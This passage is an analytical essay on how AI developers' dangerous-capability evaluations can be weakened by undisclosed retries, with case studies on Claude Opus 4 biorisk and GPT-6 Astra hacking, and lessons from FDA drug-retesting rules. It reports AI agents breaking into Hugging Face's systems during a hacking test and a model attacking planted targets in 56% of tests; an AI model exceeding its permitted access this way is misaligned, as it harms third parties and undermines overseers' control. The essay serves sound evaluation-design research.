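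Judging the final snapshot avoids this problem if the company decides which snapshot is final before it sees the results. Anthropic comes close to this by relying on its release candidates and on the trend during training, but it may have more than one candidate to choose from. Under OpenAI's framework, the company itself must select "an appropriate checkpoint" when a model might be dangerous before release. Readers of a published result would need to know how many snapshots the company tested and when it chose the one that counted.

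### What the missing runs could hide

The best-measured case of developers testing many variants and publishing the best comes from Singh and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested 27 private variants. If those variants had been equally good and their scores independent, the best score would on average have been about two standard deviations above the variant's true level. If the scores were correlated, the gain would be smaller.

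That study shows that a large company will test many variants when a website lets it and a high score brings publicity, but not that anyone does the same with dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer that hides a dangerous capability risks a disaster, lawsuits and the anger of its own staff, while a flattering place on a leaderboard carries few risks. The researchers could do the study because they had data from a website that hosted many companies' models. Most dangerous-capability evaluations run on the developer's own computers, and outsiders have no comparable record of them.

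Outsiders therefore can't estimate the share of evaluations that developers repeat after an alarm, the average number of attempts, or γ, the chance that an alarm leads to another attempt. The absence of reported retries isn't evidence of misconduct. A company may have made none, discarded runs for routine reasons such as a crashed server or a broken grader, or left out details that would help an attacker.

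Readers can still work out how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose a company reports 50 trials without a success. If it would have published the first run whatever the result, that report is 71 times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one. If a reader instead thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the company was prepared to run the evaluation up to seven times and publish only a run with no successes, the ratio falls to 43, so the report is weaker evidence but still good.

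If there is a one-in-five chance that the company would have retried without limit, the ratio falls to 2.4. Such a company would eventually publish a clean run for every dangerous model, so even a modest suspicion of this makes the report only weak evidence. With one model in ten dangerous, the odds that this one is dangerous would be about 1 to 22 after the clean report, compared with 1 to 636 if readers could be sure it was the only attempt. An honest company that made a single attempt therefore loses most of the value of its evidence unless it can show that there were no others.

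## Have past alarms and passes turned out to be right?

Another way to judge developers' decisions is to compare them with later evidence, though this is possible for only a few. Later tests largely support OpenAI's 2026 alarm about Astra's hacking ability, but they don't settle whether Anthropic's 2025 alarm about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons was right. Nobody seems to have documented a clear false pass, although one incident in 2026 comes close.

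### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use weapons of mass destruction.

Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave average scores of 25% (± 13%) to the control group, 63% (± 13%) to the group with Claude Opus 4, and 42% (± 11%) to the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time. Anthropic had decided that the risk would stay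 acceptable if a Claude group's average score was up to 2.8 times the control group's, and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

| Test | Anthropic's cutoff | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Under 50% rules the danger out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 64% |
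| Questions about biological weapons | Beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA screening | One workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

In the planning trial, Claude Opus 4 scored below the lower cutoff, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger, which was reasonable with such small groups. If the margins are standard deviations between participants and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6, and its upper end is well above the cutoff. The interval for Sonnet 4 would end at about 2.5. If the margins are standard errors, the intervals end at about 7.6 for Opus 4 and 5.3 for Sonnet 4, and the trial couldn't have ruled out the danger for either model.

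Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, although both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone that called for more evaluation. The planning trial had also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic didn't expect further testing to change the decision.

The Opus 4 alarm depended on more than these scores. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards were needed and to have time to improve them. When it released Opus 4, it was still investigating whether the model needed them, and it kept the option of returning to the old ones. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's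 Jared Kaplan said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

### What did later laboratory trials find?

Writing a good plan is much easier than growing a virus. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot, which it described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for it to help. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported a trial of this kind.

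In a much larger laboratory trial that summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. To succeed, a participant had to complete three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

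Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also got further on average, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

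The best argument that Anthropic's alarm was false is that both intervals end just below 2.8, a cutoff Anthropic originally derived from an analysis of real-world risk. It adopted a similar cutoff for written plans to be cautious. But the first interval is based on only nine successes. If AI models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time.

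The trial also left out the planning and acquisition stages, where Anthropic had found the larger effect. Its participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using the models, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences. More skilled users might have got better help. The trial therefore doesn't show that the alarm was false, though it makes a very large effect on novices' laboratory work unlikely. That effect could be anywhere from nothing to substantial.

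### Why "cannot rule out" is not a finding of danger

A developer can announce that it cannot rule out a capability without having proved that the model is dangerous. In the running example, a model that succeeds twice in 50 trials sets off an alarm if the cutoff allows at most one success. Yet a safe model is 2.4 times as likely as a dangerous one to get exactly two successes, so the result is evidence of safety. The alarm can still be justified, because releasing a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a safe one.

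If Claude Opus 4 turned out to lack the capability, Anthropic's alarm would count as false, even if the decision was sensible given what the company knew in May 2025. To find out how often a cutoff gives false alarms, we therefore need to know what the models could actually do.

### Astra and hacking

OpenAI did not use a single numerical cutoff for its alarm about Astra. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

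OpenAI gathered stronger evidence between its first announcement and its final verdict. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that could take control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

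Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gave a more mixed picture. It compared the released model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. This is clear evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's rating was right, because a model could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail the hardest challenges in another organisation's test.

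The strongest independent evidence came in December from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra broke in on 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

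GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven completed runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would break into this network at least 76% of the time under the same conditions. The larger uncertainty is whether it would do as well under other conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

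Switching off the safeguards was appropriate because the test was meant to measure ability. The other two conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-defended real one. The results therefore support OpenAI's alarm, but they don't prove that Astra could break into a company whose staff were actively defending its network.

They also can't show that the alarm was already correct on August 7. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and then resumed smaller-scale work, so the model the institute tested may have been more capable than the one OpenAI first flagged.

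### Has a dangerous model passed?

GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the few models whose pass outsiders later checked. OpenAI had rated its hacking ability High rather than Critical, which counts as a pass at the Critical level. Sol's failure to break into the Zero Energy network is consistent with that rating, but a few failed runs are weak evidence. If it made 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its true success rate there could still be as high as 22%.

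The closest thing to a documented false pass is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated one unreleased model involved. If OpenAI had earlier cleared that model on a specific evaluation, that clearance could be a false pass. Without a published result and cutoff, outsiders can't tell whether the model had a lucky run, the test was poor, or OpenAI had never tested for the relevant ability.

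OpenAI later concluded that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Even if that's true, it doesn't show whether an evaluation had missed the capability.

A break-in can also reveal more about what a model is willing to do than about what it is able to do. After the incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and placed tempting targets nearby. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those targets in 56% of the tests in which it was told to develop exploits. Astra was better at hacking but never tried to attack them.

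Other companies had similar incidents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A model doesn't need Critical-level skill for that, so connecting the test to the internet could have been a mistake even if the developer correctly rated the model below Critical.

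### Why these cases give no error rate

Two alarms are too few to measure an error rate, even if everyone agreed on whether each was right. If one were right and the other wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alarms that are right would run from about 1% to 99%. Both are also famous cases and may not resemble alarms that developers resolved privately.

Collecting more alarms wouldn't solve the problem on its own. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, researchers who rechecked every alarm would find that 71% were false. But they couldn't work out the false-alarm rate without knowing how many safe models had passed, and they would miss all three false passes.

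Waiting to see whether anyone misuses a model wouldn't reliably show whether an alarm or a pass was right. If nobody misuses a model after an alarm, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless. A model that passed may also be dangerous but not yet misused because nobody capable has tried.

To estimate both error rates, researchers would need a record of every evaluation that developers started, with the exact model version, the cutoff and the result. They would then have to give a better test to saved copies of those models, including a random sample of the ones that passed. The people running the second test shouldn't know the first result. If researchers rechecked every alarm but only one in ten passes, they could count each rechecked pass ten times to correct for the difference.

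The better test would also have to measure what the model could do with the tools available when the developer made its decision. Better tools a year later might make the same model dangerous. That would matter to anyone still using it, but it would be a different mistake from misjudging the model originally.

Such a record would take years to become informative. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of dangerous models pass, researchers would need at least 59 models that really had the capability, all of which had set off an alarm. Testing one model known to be dangerous repeatedly would be much quicker, but it wouldn't show how often the evaluation would miss other models whose abilities are harder to draw out.

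## How do drug regulators handle retests of a failed batch?

Drug manufacturers face much the same temptation as AI developers to repeat a failed test. A manufacturer tests each batch before selling it, and a result outside the permitted range could mean either a bad batch or a bad measurement. Regulators call such a result "out of specification", and it corresponds to an alarm in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Testing again costs far less than throwing the batch away. Regulators call retesting until a batch passes "testing into compliance".

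The best-known American ruling on retesting failed drug batches is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey issued in February 1993.

### The case against Barr Laboratories

The government accused Barr, which then made sixty drug products, of selling batches that had failed their tests. It alleged that Barr threw out failing results because it assumed the laboratory had made a mistake, because a retest had passed, or after testing a different part of the batch. Barr denied all of this.

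The two sides disagreed about what counted as a failure. The government argued that a single out-of-specification result meant the batch failed, unless the manufacturer could show that the result was invalid. Its expert said one bad tablet among a million tested would be enough. Barr replied that one bad result among many measurements was not a failure until further tests confirmed it.

The government's rule would have penalised careful manufacturers. If chance puts 5% of results from a good batch outside the permitted range, ten tests will produce at least one such result 40% of the time. Barr's rule had the opposite weakness, because only failing results were checked again.

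Judge Alfred Wolin called the government's approach extreme but did not accept Barr's either. Under the ruling, a manufacturer must investigate before it retests. For a single bad result, the analyst and a supervisor check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and record what they find. If they find a laboratory mistake, a limited retest replaces the first result. If the fault lies in how the company made the drug, the first result was genuine and retesting cannot make the batch acceptable. If they can't find a cause, the company may retest more extensively to see whether the first result was a fluke.

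A company's retesting procedure must set in advance the point at which testing ends, and if the results are still unsatisfactory then, the company must reject the batch. The court left the number of retests to scientific judgement and told companies to consider the product's history as well. It was stricter about taking a new sample from the batch, which requires evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative.

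The government asked for fifteen batches to be recalled, and the court ordered the recall of twelve. Eight of those had failed both the first test and the retest, but Barr had released them because a new sample passed. The court excluded a batch of a thyroid drug from the recall because Barr had documented the analyst's mistake and repeated the test correctly. It also stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until the company showed that its manufacturing processes were reliable, but declined to shut the company down.

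### Why seven passes out of eight?

In a footnote, the court gave a rough idea of how much retesting is enough. Three passing results out of four cannot overcome a failure, nor can five out of six, "but possibly 7 of 8". The court cited a government inspector's testimony for these figures and gave no calculation.

A simple one fits them well. Suppose a batch's true strength is exactly at the lower limit, and measurement errors are equally likely in either direction. The batch then passes any one test half the time, and a weaker batch passes less often. The chance of at least seven passes in eight independent tests is

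[C(8, 7) + C(8, 8)] / 2⁸ = 9/256, or about 3.5%

The table compares this borderline batch with a good one that passes each test 95% of the time.

| Passes required | Borderline batch | Good batch |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 4 | 31% | 99% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 11% | 97% |
| At least 7 of 8 | 3.5% | 94% |
| At least 1 of 8 | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

Of the court's three figures, only seven passes in eight tests brings the borderline batch's chance of passing below the usual 5%. A manufacturer who tests that batch up to eight times and keeps the first pass will release it almost every time.

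The calculation assumes that the manufacturer always runs eight tests, but in practice it retests only after a failure. The borderline batch passes its first test half the time and goes on sale without a retest. Requiring seven straight passes after a failure raises the batch's total chance of release only from 50% to 50.4%. Barr's procedure for chemical tests required two passing retests and a passing average, which could have raised the chance to as much as 62.5%. A strict retest rule can therefore keep retests from adding many false passes, but it doesn't reduce the number that a weak first test lets through.

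In the running example, with one success allowed in 50 trials, requiring seven further passes after a failure would leave the dangerous model's chance of being cleared at 3.4%. But a safe model would pass seven times in a row only 12% of the time, so the false-alarm rate would fall only from 26% to 23%, for up to 350 extra trials. The good drug batch would pass seven retests in a row 70% of the time, which would cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.5%. The rule suits a precise test that rarely fails a good product, unlike a 50-trial evaluation with a strict cutoff.

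### The FDA's rules

Within months, the FDA added much of the ruling to its *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993), although it told inspectors not to treat the ruling as binding precedent. Its current advice on chemical tests, also non-binding, is *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that this edition made only minor changes to the 2006 version.

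The FDA advises manufacturers to specify the maximum number of retests in advance. The number can depend on how variable the test method is, but not on the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. Exceptions should be rare, and the company's quality unit must approve a written plan before any extra retesting starts.

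The company should report every result, passing or failing, and consider them all when deciding whether to release the batch. It can set aside a failure only if it has documented an event during the test that could reasonably have caused the result. A passing retest is not evidence of a laboratory error. The company has to keep the original data even when it sets a failure aside.

An analyst who spills a sample should record the spill immediately and not finish the test just to see the result. Otherwise, the company could use the spill as an excuse only when the result is bad. The FDA also wants the laboratory to check its figures before it discards the solutions it tested, because the solutions may need to be examined again.

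The guidance warns against averaging a failed result with later ones. Suppose a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount. The first test gives 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average of 90% is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest that the measurements are unreliable.

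An average of 90% also leaves no margin for error. If single measurements typically vary by one percentage point, the average of three would have to reach about 91% for the company to be 95% confident that the true strength was at least 90%. Adding up the successes from several runs of an AI evaluation, as in the earlier example with 350 trials, avoids this problem if the cutoff for the total includes a margin.

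In another of the FDA's examples, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a thorough investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or the manufacturing, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests, the company might release the batch. Seven of the eight results again pass, but the margin matters more than the number of passes. Seven retests at 90.1% would also have passed, but they would have made the first result look believable.

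### Do manufacturers follow the rules?

The industry news item *FDA Warning Letter* summarises a warning letter that the FDA sent in March 2022 to Ultra Seal, a drug manufacturer. The company had been investigating contamination in 22 lots. It changed its test method and retested the lots, but they failed again. It then switched to a new method that it had never validated, got passing results and released the lots.

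In a July letter to *Spa De Soleil, Inc* (2026), the FDA said the company had not properly investigated 51 unsatisfactory results from the water it used in its products. When the water failed a microbiological test, the company took new samples, retested until it got a pass and kept using the water. Later that month, the agency wrote to ABS Corporation, which makes veterinary drugs. According to a news item headed *FDA Warning Letter*, ABS had retested three bottles from a failed batch. Two failed again, but ABS averaged the three results and released the batch. In a separate case, 17 samples exceeded an upper limit, and the company crossed out the limit and wrote in a higher one.

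These letters don't show how common the practice is, because they cover only companies that the FDA caught. They do show that written rules depend on inspection. An inspector who saw only the final certificate would have found nothing wrong at Ultra Seal. Under the 1993 guide, inspectors should review the analysis of retested batches and look for missing measurements, deleted computer files and selectively copied results.

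### Did the ruling make a small problem into a large one?

In *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007), an article for the trade magazine BioPharm International, industry consultant Steven Kuwahara argues that the ruling and the FDA's later rules turned a minor quality-control matter into a major one. Manufacturers commonly set the permitted range at two standard deviations on either side of the average, so about 5% of results fall outside it even when nothing is wrong. Statisticians had known for decades how to handle this, by repeating the test enough times to tell a fluke from a real fault. The ruling made companies investigate an out-of-range result before they could retest to find out whether it was random.

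Investigating every failure could be a considerable burden, because most failures come from good batches when bad ones are rare. If only 1% of batches are bad, about five out of six investigations will concern a good batch, even if every bad one fails its first test.

Kuwahara also argues that the extra work encourages laboratories to blame bad results on their own mistakes to finish investigations quickly, which can lead to testing into compliance. The FDA's letter to *Rhyz Analytical Labs* (2025) gives some support to this worry. The laboratory had accepted the same explanation for bad results in at least five investigations without enough evidence.

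The opinion and the guidance contain a reasonable reply in favor of investigating before retesting. A retest can't reveal why the first test failed, and the evidence that could, such as the original solutions, may soon be gone. The ruling also requires much less work after a single bad result than after repeated ones. Kuwahara, who has heard of companies ordering seven or eight retests to get a pass, doesn't defend that practice, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to look for a cause before or after repeating the test.

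The court rejected any inflexible retesting rule and wrote only that seven out of eight might be enough. Some companies still adopted a "seven replicate rule" after the case. Kuwahara calls the idea behind that rule completely unscientific, and makes a good argument that the right number of retests depends on how variable the product and the test are. The FDA's guidance likewise lets the number vary with the test method.

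### What carries over to AI evaluations?

The limits on retesting are the easiest of these rules to apply to AI evaluations. An AI developer can also fix the maximum number of attempts in advance, count every result, and require evidence of a fault other than the unwelcome score. Developers have one advantage over drug companies, because a chemical test may use up its sample, while a developer can save every transcript and have someone grade the same attempts again. Regrading corrects grading errors without giving the model another chance at a lucky result.

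The comparison with AI evaluations works less well when we consider what is being tested. When a laboratory measures the strength of a well-mixed sample, every sound test measures the same quantity, so if one result is 89.5% and seven are near 99%, something probably went wrong in the test that gave 89.5%. An AI evaluation is more like a test of whether all the tablets in a batch are equally strong, where one tablet can be bad and the next fifty good even if the laboratory made no mistake.

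Barr had a batch like this of aspirin with codeine. One of the first ten tablets contained only 64.8% of the labelled codeine. Barr tested fifty more, which all passed, and released the batch. The court ordered a recall, partly because the product had a history of uneven tablets and nobody had shown that the first ten were unrepresentative. Finding one bad tablet in 60 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 7.7% of the batch being bad. Similarly, if a model breaks into a test network once and then fails fifty times, the failures don't show that the break-in was a measurement error. If the transcript shows that the break-in was real, the evaluator has to count it.

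A drug's specified properties are also much easier to measure than an AI model's dangerous capabilities. A laboratory can check its method on material of known strength, and a drug with 89% of the labelled amount is below a 90% limit even if someone disagrees with the limit. A developer who dislikes the result of an AI evaluation can argue that the task was a poor stand-in for real harm, and rechecking the equipment won't settle that dispute.

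The largest difference is that a batch stays the same between tests, apart from some ageing, while an AI developer can change the model, the prompts and the grading. Drug rules allow for changes of method. The court accepted that Barr was justified in repeating one strength test after the FDA had revised the method, though it recalled that batch because of a different test. Ultra Seal changed the method on its own and used the new one without validating it. AI evaluators can't solve the problem by freezing their methods, because they often discover what a model can do by using better prompts and tools.

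Manufacturers can also change the product. The rules let them remix an uneven powder and test it again, but the court warned that frequent remixing suggests a faulty process and casts doubt even on batches that passed the first time. A developer who repeatedly has to retrain models to get them under a cutoff likewise has reason to recheck related models that passed. A good track record is weaker evidence in AI, because a manufacturer makes the same drug by the same recipe each time, while a new model is usually meant to be more capable than the last.

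Once a company has rejected a batch, the FDA places no limit on further tests to find out what went wrong. The same rule would suit AI developers. After an evaluation flags a dangerous capability, they could rerun it a hundred times to understand the result without weakening the cutoff, provided none of those runs could be used to clear the model.

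## Which rules keep a stricter cutoff effective?

Retries weaken a stricter cutoff because the developer can discard a bad result. Drug regulators prevent this by capping retests and counting every result. AI developers could adopt both rules. They could also base the decision on the worst result, pay a fee for each attempt, register each evaluation before running it, or have someone else run the test.

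### Three runs under different rules

Suppose a developer can run the 50-trial evaluation three times. If the only rule is a cap on attempts, the best of the three results determines whether the developer passes. The developer could instead add up the successes from all three runs, or use only the worst result.

| Result that decides | Successes allowed | False passes | False alarms | Average trials for a safe model |
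|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 3.4% | 26% | 50 |
| Best of three runs | 1 per run | 9.8% | 1.8% | 67 |
| Best of three runs | 0 per run | 1.5% | 26% | 102 |
| Total of three runs | 7 in 150 trials | 1.4% | 1.1% | 150 |
| Total of three runs | 6 in 150 trials | 0.6% | 3.2% | 150 |
| Worst of three runs | 3 per run | 1.6% | 5.2% | 147 |
| Worst of three runs | 1 per run | under 0.1% | 60% | 114 |

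Each rule can bring false passes down to about 1.5%, but the false alarm rate is then 26% if the best run decides, 5.2% if the worst run decides and 1.1% if the total decides. The total does best because it uses every trial. A stricter cutoff also remains effective under that rule. Allowing six successes instead of seven more than halves the false passes, and one lucky run can't reverse the effect.

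The figures for the total assume that the developer always completes all three runs. A developer who wants to stop as soon as the total looks good enough needs either limits set in advance for each time they check it, or an e-value.

Letting the worst run decide multiplies false alarms if the developer keeps the cutoff meant for a single run, since 60% of safe models then set off an alarm. Allowing three successes per run largely fixes this. Judging by the total across runs still gives lower error rates, so there is little reason to prefer the worst run when the runs are exact repeats of one test.

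That changes if the runs use different prompts. In the earlier example with three sets of prompts, only one set brings out the dangerous model's full 10% success rate. If the result depends on total successes, with a cutoff of seven, the dangerous model passes 60% of the time because the two weak sets dilute the strong one. If it depends on the worst run, with a cutoff of three, the model passes 24% of the time. A stricter cutoff would lower that figure but cause more false alarms.

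### Registration and outside testing

To register an evaluation, the developer records the model version, the tasks, the grading and the cutoff before the run starts. This takes very little effort and doesn't change the error rates of a single run, but it lets outsiders count the attempts. A developer who is relying on luck also gains nothing from private rehearsals, because only the registered run counts.

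Rehearsals can still reveal which prompts are weak. If the developer registers one of the two weak sets in the example above, the dangerous model will pass 74% of the time. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the prompts, or at least check them on a model known to have the capability. Registration also needs a cap on attempts or a rule that counts every run, because otherwise the developer can register another attempt.

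An outside evaluator could run one fresh evaluation after the developer's own tests and treat the result as final. The developer's retries would then not affect the outcome, and the error rates would be those of a single evaluation. The outside evaluator would still need more than 50 trials to avoid failing too many safe models.

This protection disappears if the developer can choose among evaluators after seeing their results. Hiring five and publishing the most favourable report is equivalent to making five attempts, and raises the false-pass rate to 16%. Outside testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

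### Charging for attempts

Economists have studied a similar problem in drug approval, where a company pays for a trial and profits if the regulator approves its product. Suppose the company knows that the product is bad. An attempt costs *C*, approval is worth *R*, and the test passes a bad product with probability α. The expected profit from one attempt is

α*R* − *C*

The company won't bother if α is below *C*/*R*. In 2016, the economist Aleksey Tetenov built a theory of significance levels on this condition. As *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) restates the theory, a regulator who wants the best worst-case result should keep the chance of approving any harmful product at or below the ratio of the applicant's cost to its gain. The theory assumes that the applicant knows whether the product is harmful and that the experiment is fixed in advance.

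The same condition applies to retries if each one costs *C*. A failed attempt doesn't change α or *R*, so a charge that makes the first attempt unprofitable also makes every retry unprofitable. For an AI developer, *R* is the extra profit from a pass compared with an alarm, because the company can often still sell a model after an alarm if it adds safeguards. *C* excludes the cost of building the model, which the company has already spent.

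A stricter cutoff works well with a charge for each attempt, because a smaller charge is then enough to deter a developer who knows that the model is dangerous. Suppose a pass is worth $100 million. If the cutoff allows one success in 50 trials, the charge has to exceed $3.4 million per attempt. If it allows none, about $515,000 is enough. A safe model needs more attempts at the stricter cutoff, 2.7 on average instead of 1.4, but its developer pays less in total, about $1.4 million instead of $4.6 million.

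Developers rarely know that a model is dangerous, however. Suppose a developer cares only about profit, initially sees a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and raises that estimate after each alarm. With one success allowed and a charge of $10 million, trying again stays profitable until the fourth alarm. The charge then acts like a cap of four attempts, and a dangerous model passes 13% of the time. A regulator would also have to estimate *R*, which the developer has an incentive to understate.

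*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends a stricter significance level for drug trials, about *C*/(4*R*). A profit-seeking company applies only if its chance of approval is at least *C*/*R*. If the chance of a false approval is at most a quarter of that, no more than a quarter of approvals can be false. A quarter is far too many for dangerous AI models. If the charge is a tenth of the gain, limiting wrong passes to 1% of all passes would require a false-pass rate of 0.1%, which takes 66 trials without a success. The calculation again assumes that each applicant makes one attempt.

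A stricter cutoff can also change who applies and how much data they collect. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models both choices, with applicants paying a fixed cost plus a cost per sample. An AI company that expects a false alarm might similarly run more trials, or skip the evaluation if the law allows it.

### Who decides when to stop?

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares approval systems that give different powers to the applicant and the regulator. The applicant pays for research and shares the results as they come in. If gathering information is costly enough, giving the applicant authority over the decision is best for society. One likely reason is that a regulator who doesn't pay for research has little incentive to stop asking for more.

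Automated AI evaluations are too cheap to meet that condition. The argument is stronger for laboratory studies with novices, but welfare in the model is the sum of the applicant's and the regulator's payoffs, so harm to the public counts only if the regulator takes it into account. The applicant in the model also doesn't hide results, whereas a developer that leaves out a failed run does.

*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) studies an applicant who experiments in private and can hide unfavourable results. The applicant can still persuade a decision maker by showing enough favourable results if each experiment is accurate enough. Persuasion becomes impossible if the applicant can show only a limited number of results and has too much to gain.

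The running example illustrates both findings. Suppose each run of an evaluation costs $1,000, passing is worth $1 million, and outsiders see only the runs that pass. If the cutoff allows one success, a dangerous model needs about 30 runs to produce one pass. A regulator that asks for a single pass learns nothing from it, because the developer can fake it for $30,000. If the regulator asks for 34 passes, faking them would take about 1,006 runs and cost more than passing is worth, while a safe model would need about 46 runs. Under a stricter cutoff that allows no successes, the regulator needs to ask for only six passes, which a safe model would produce in about 16 runs on average. A stricter cutoff therefore helps even when failed runs stay hidden, provided the regulator knows the costs and gains and asks for enough passes. If passing were worth $1 billion, the regulator would have to ask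 for a thousand times as many.

Secrecy can even improve the evidence. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) models an applicant who designs the experiments and hides some of the results. Under the best equilibria for the two sides, the decision maker gets better information than when experiments are public, and the applicant succeeds less often. This can happen because a suspicious decision maker demands much stronger evidence. The effect does little to help a regulator who has promised to accept one clean run, because that regulator can't demand stronger evidence when suspicious.

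Registering one evaluation doesn't remove the suspicion either. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers someone who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run others and choose which to disclose. If the audience is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments are possible, and disclosing them selectively could help the person, they can't do as well as someone who could credibly promise to run only one. Developers therefore have their own reason to want a complete record of runs, since it would make their good results more believable.

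*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a system in which the regulator sees the result of every trial. The applicant chooses the size of each trial and can stop at any time. The regulator approves the product once a running e-value reaches 1/κ, which limits the chance of approving an ineffective product to κ. It then refunds part of the applicant's testing costs.

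In simulations based on antibiotic development, this system increased social utility by more than 35% compared with standard single-stage trials. The result assumes that the applicant updates its beliefs correctly and that the costs and benefits are known. It also assumes that society benefits equally from every approved product, whether or not it works, so only the limit κ accounts for harm. That may be acceptable for an ineffective antibiotic, but falsely passing a dangerous AI model could do enormous damage.

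Drug trials can cost enough to keep a useful product off the market. The subsidy addresses that problem, which AI companies mostly don't have. The part worth borrowing is that every result reaches the regulator and counts. A model would have to fail 46 trials in a row for the proposed e-value to show, at the 5% level, that it succeeds less than 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio used earlier needs 36 failures in a row, because it is designed for a safe model with a 2% success rate.

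### What do current laws require?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, using standardised and up-to-date methods, and to document their attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it commit to scientifically rigorous and reproducible evaluations and, in many cases, to using independent outside evaluators.

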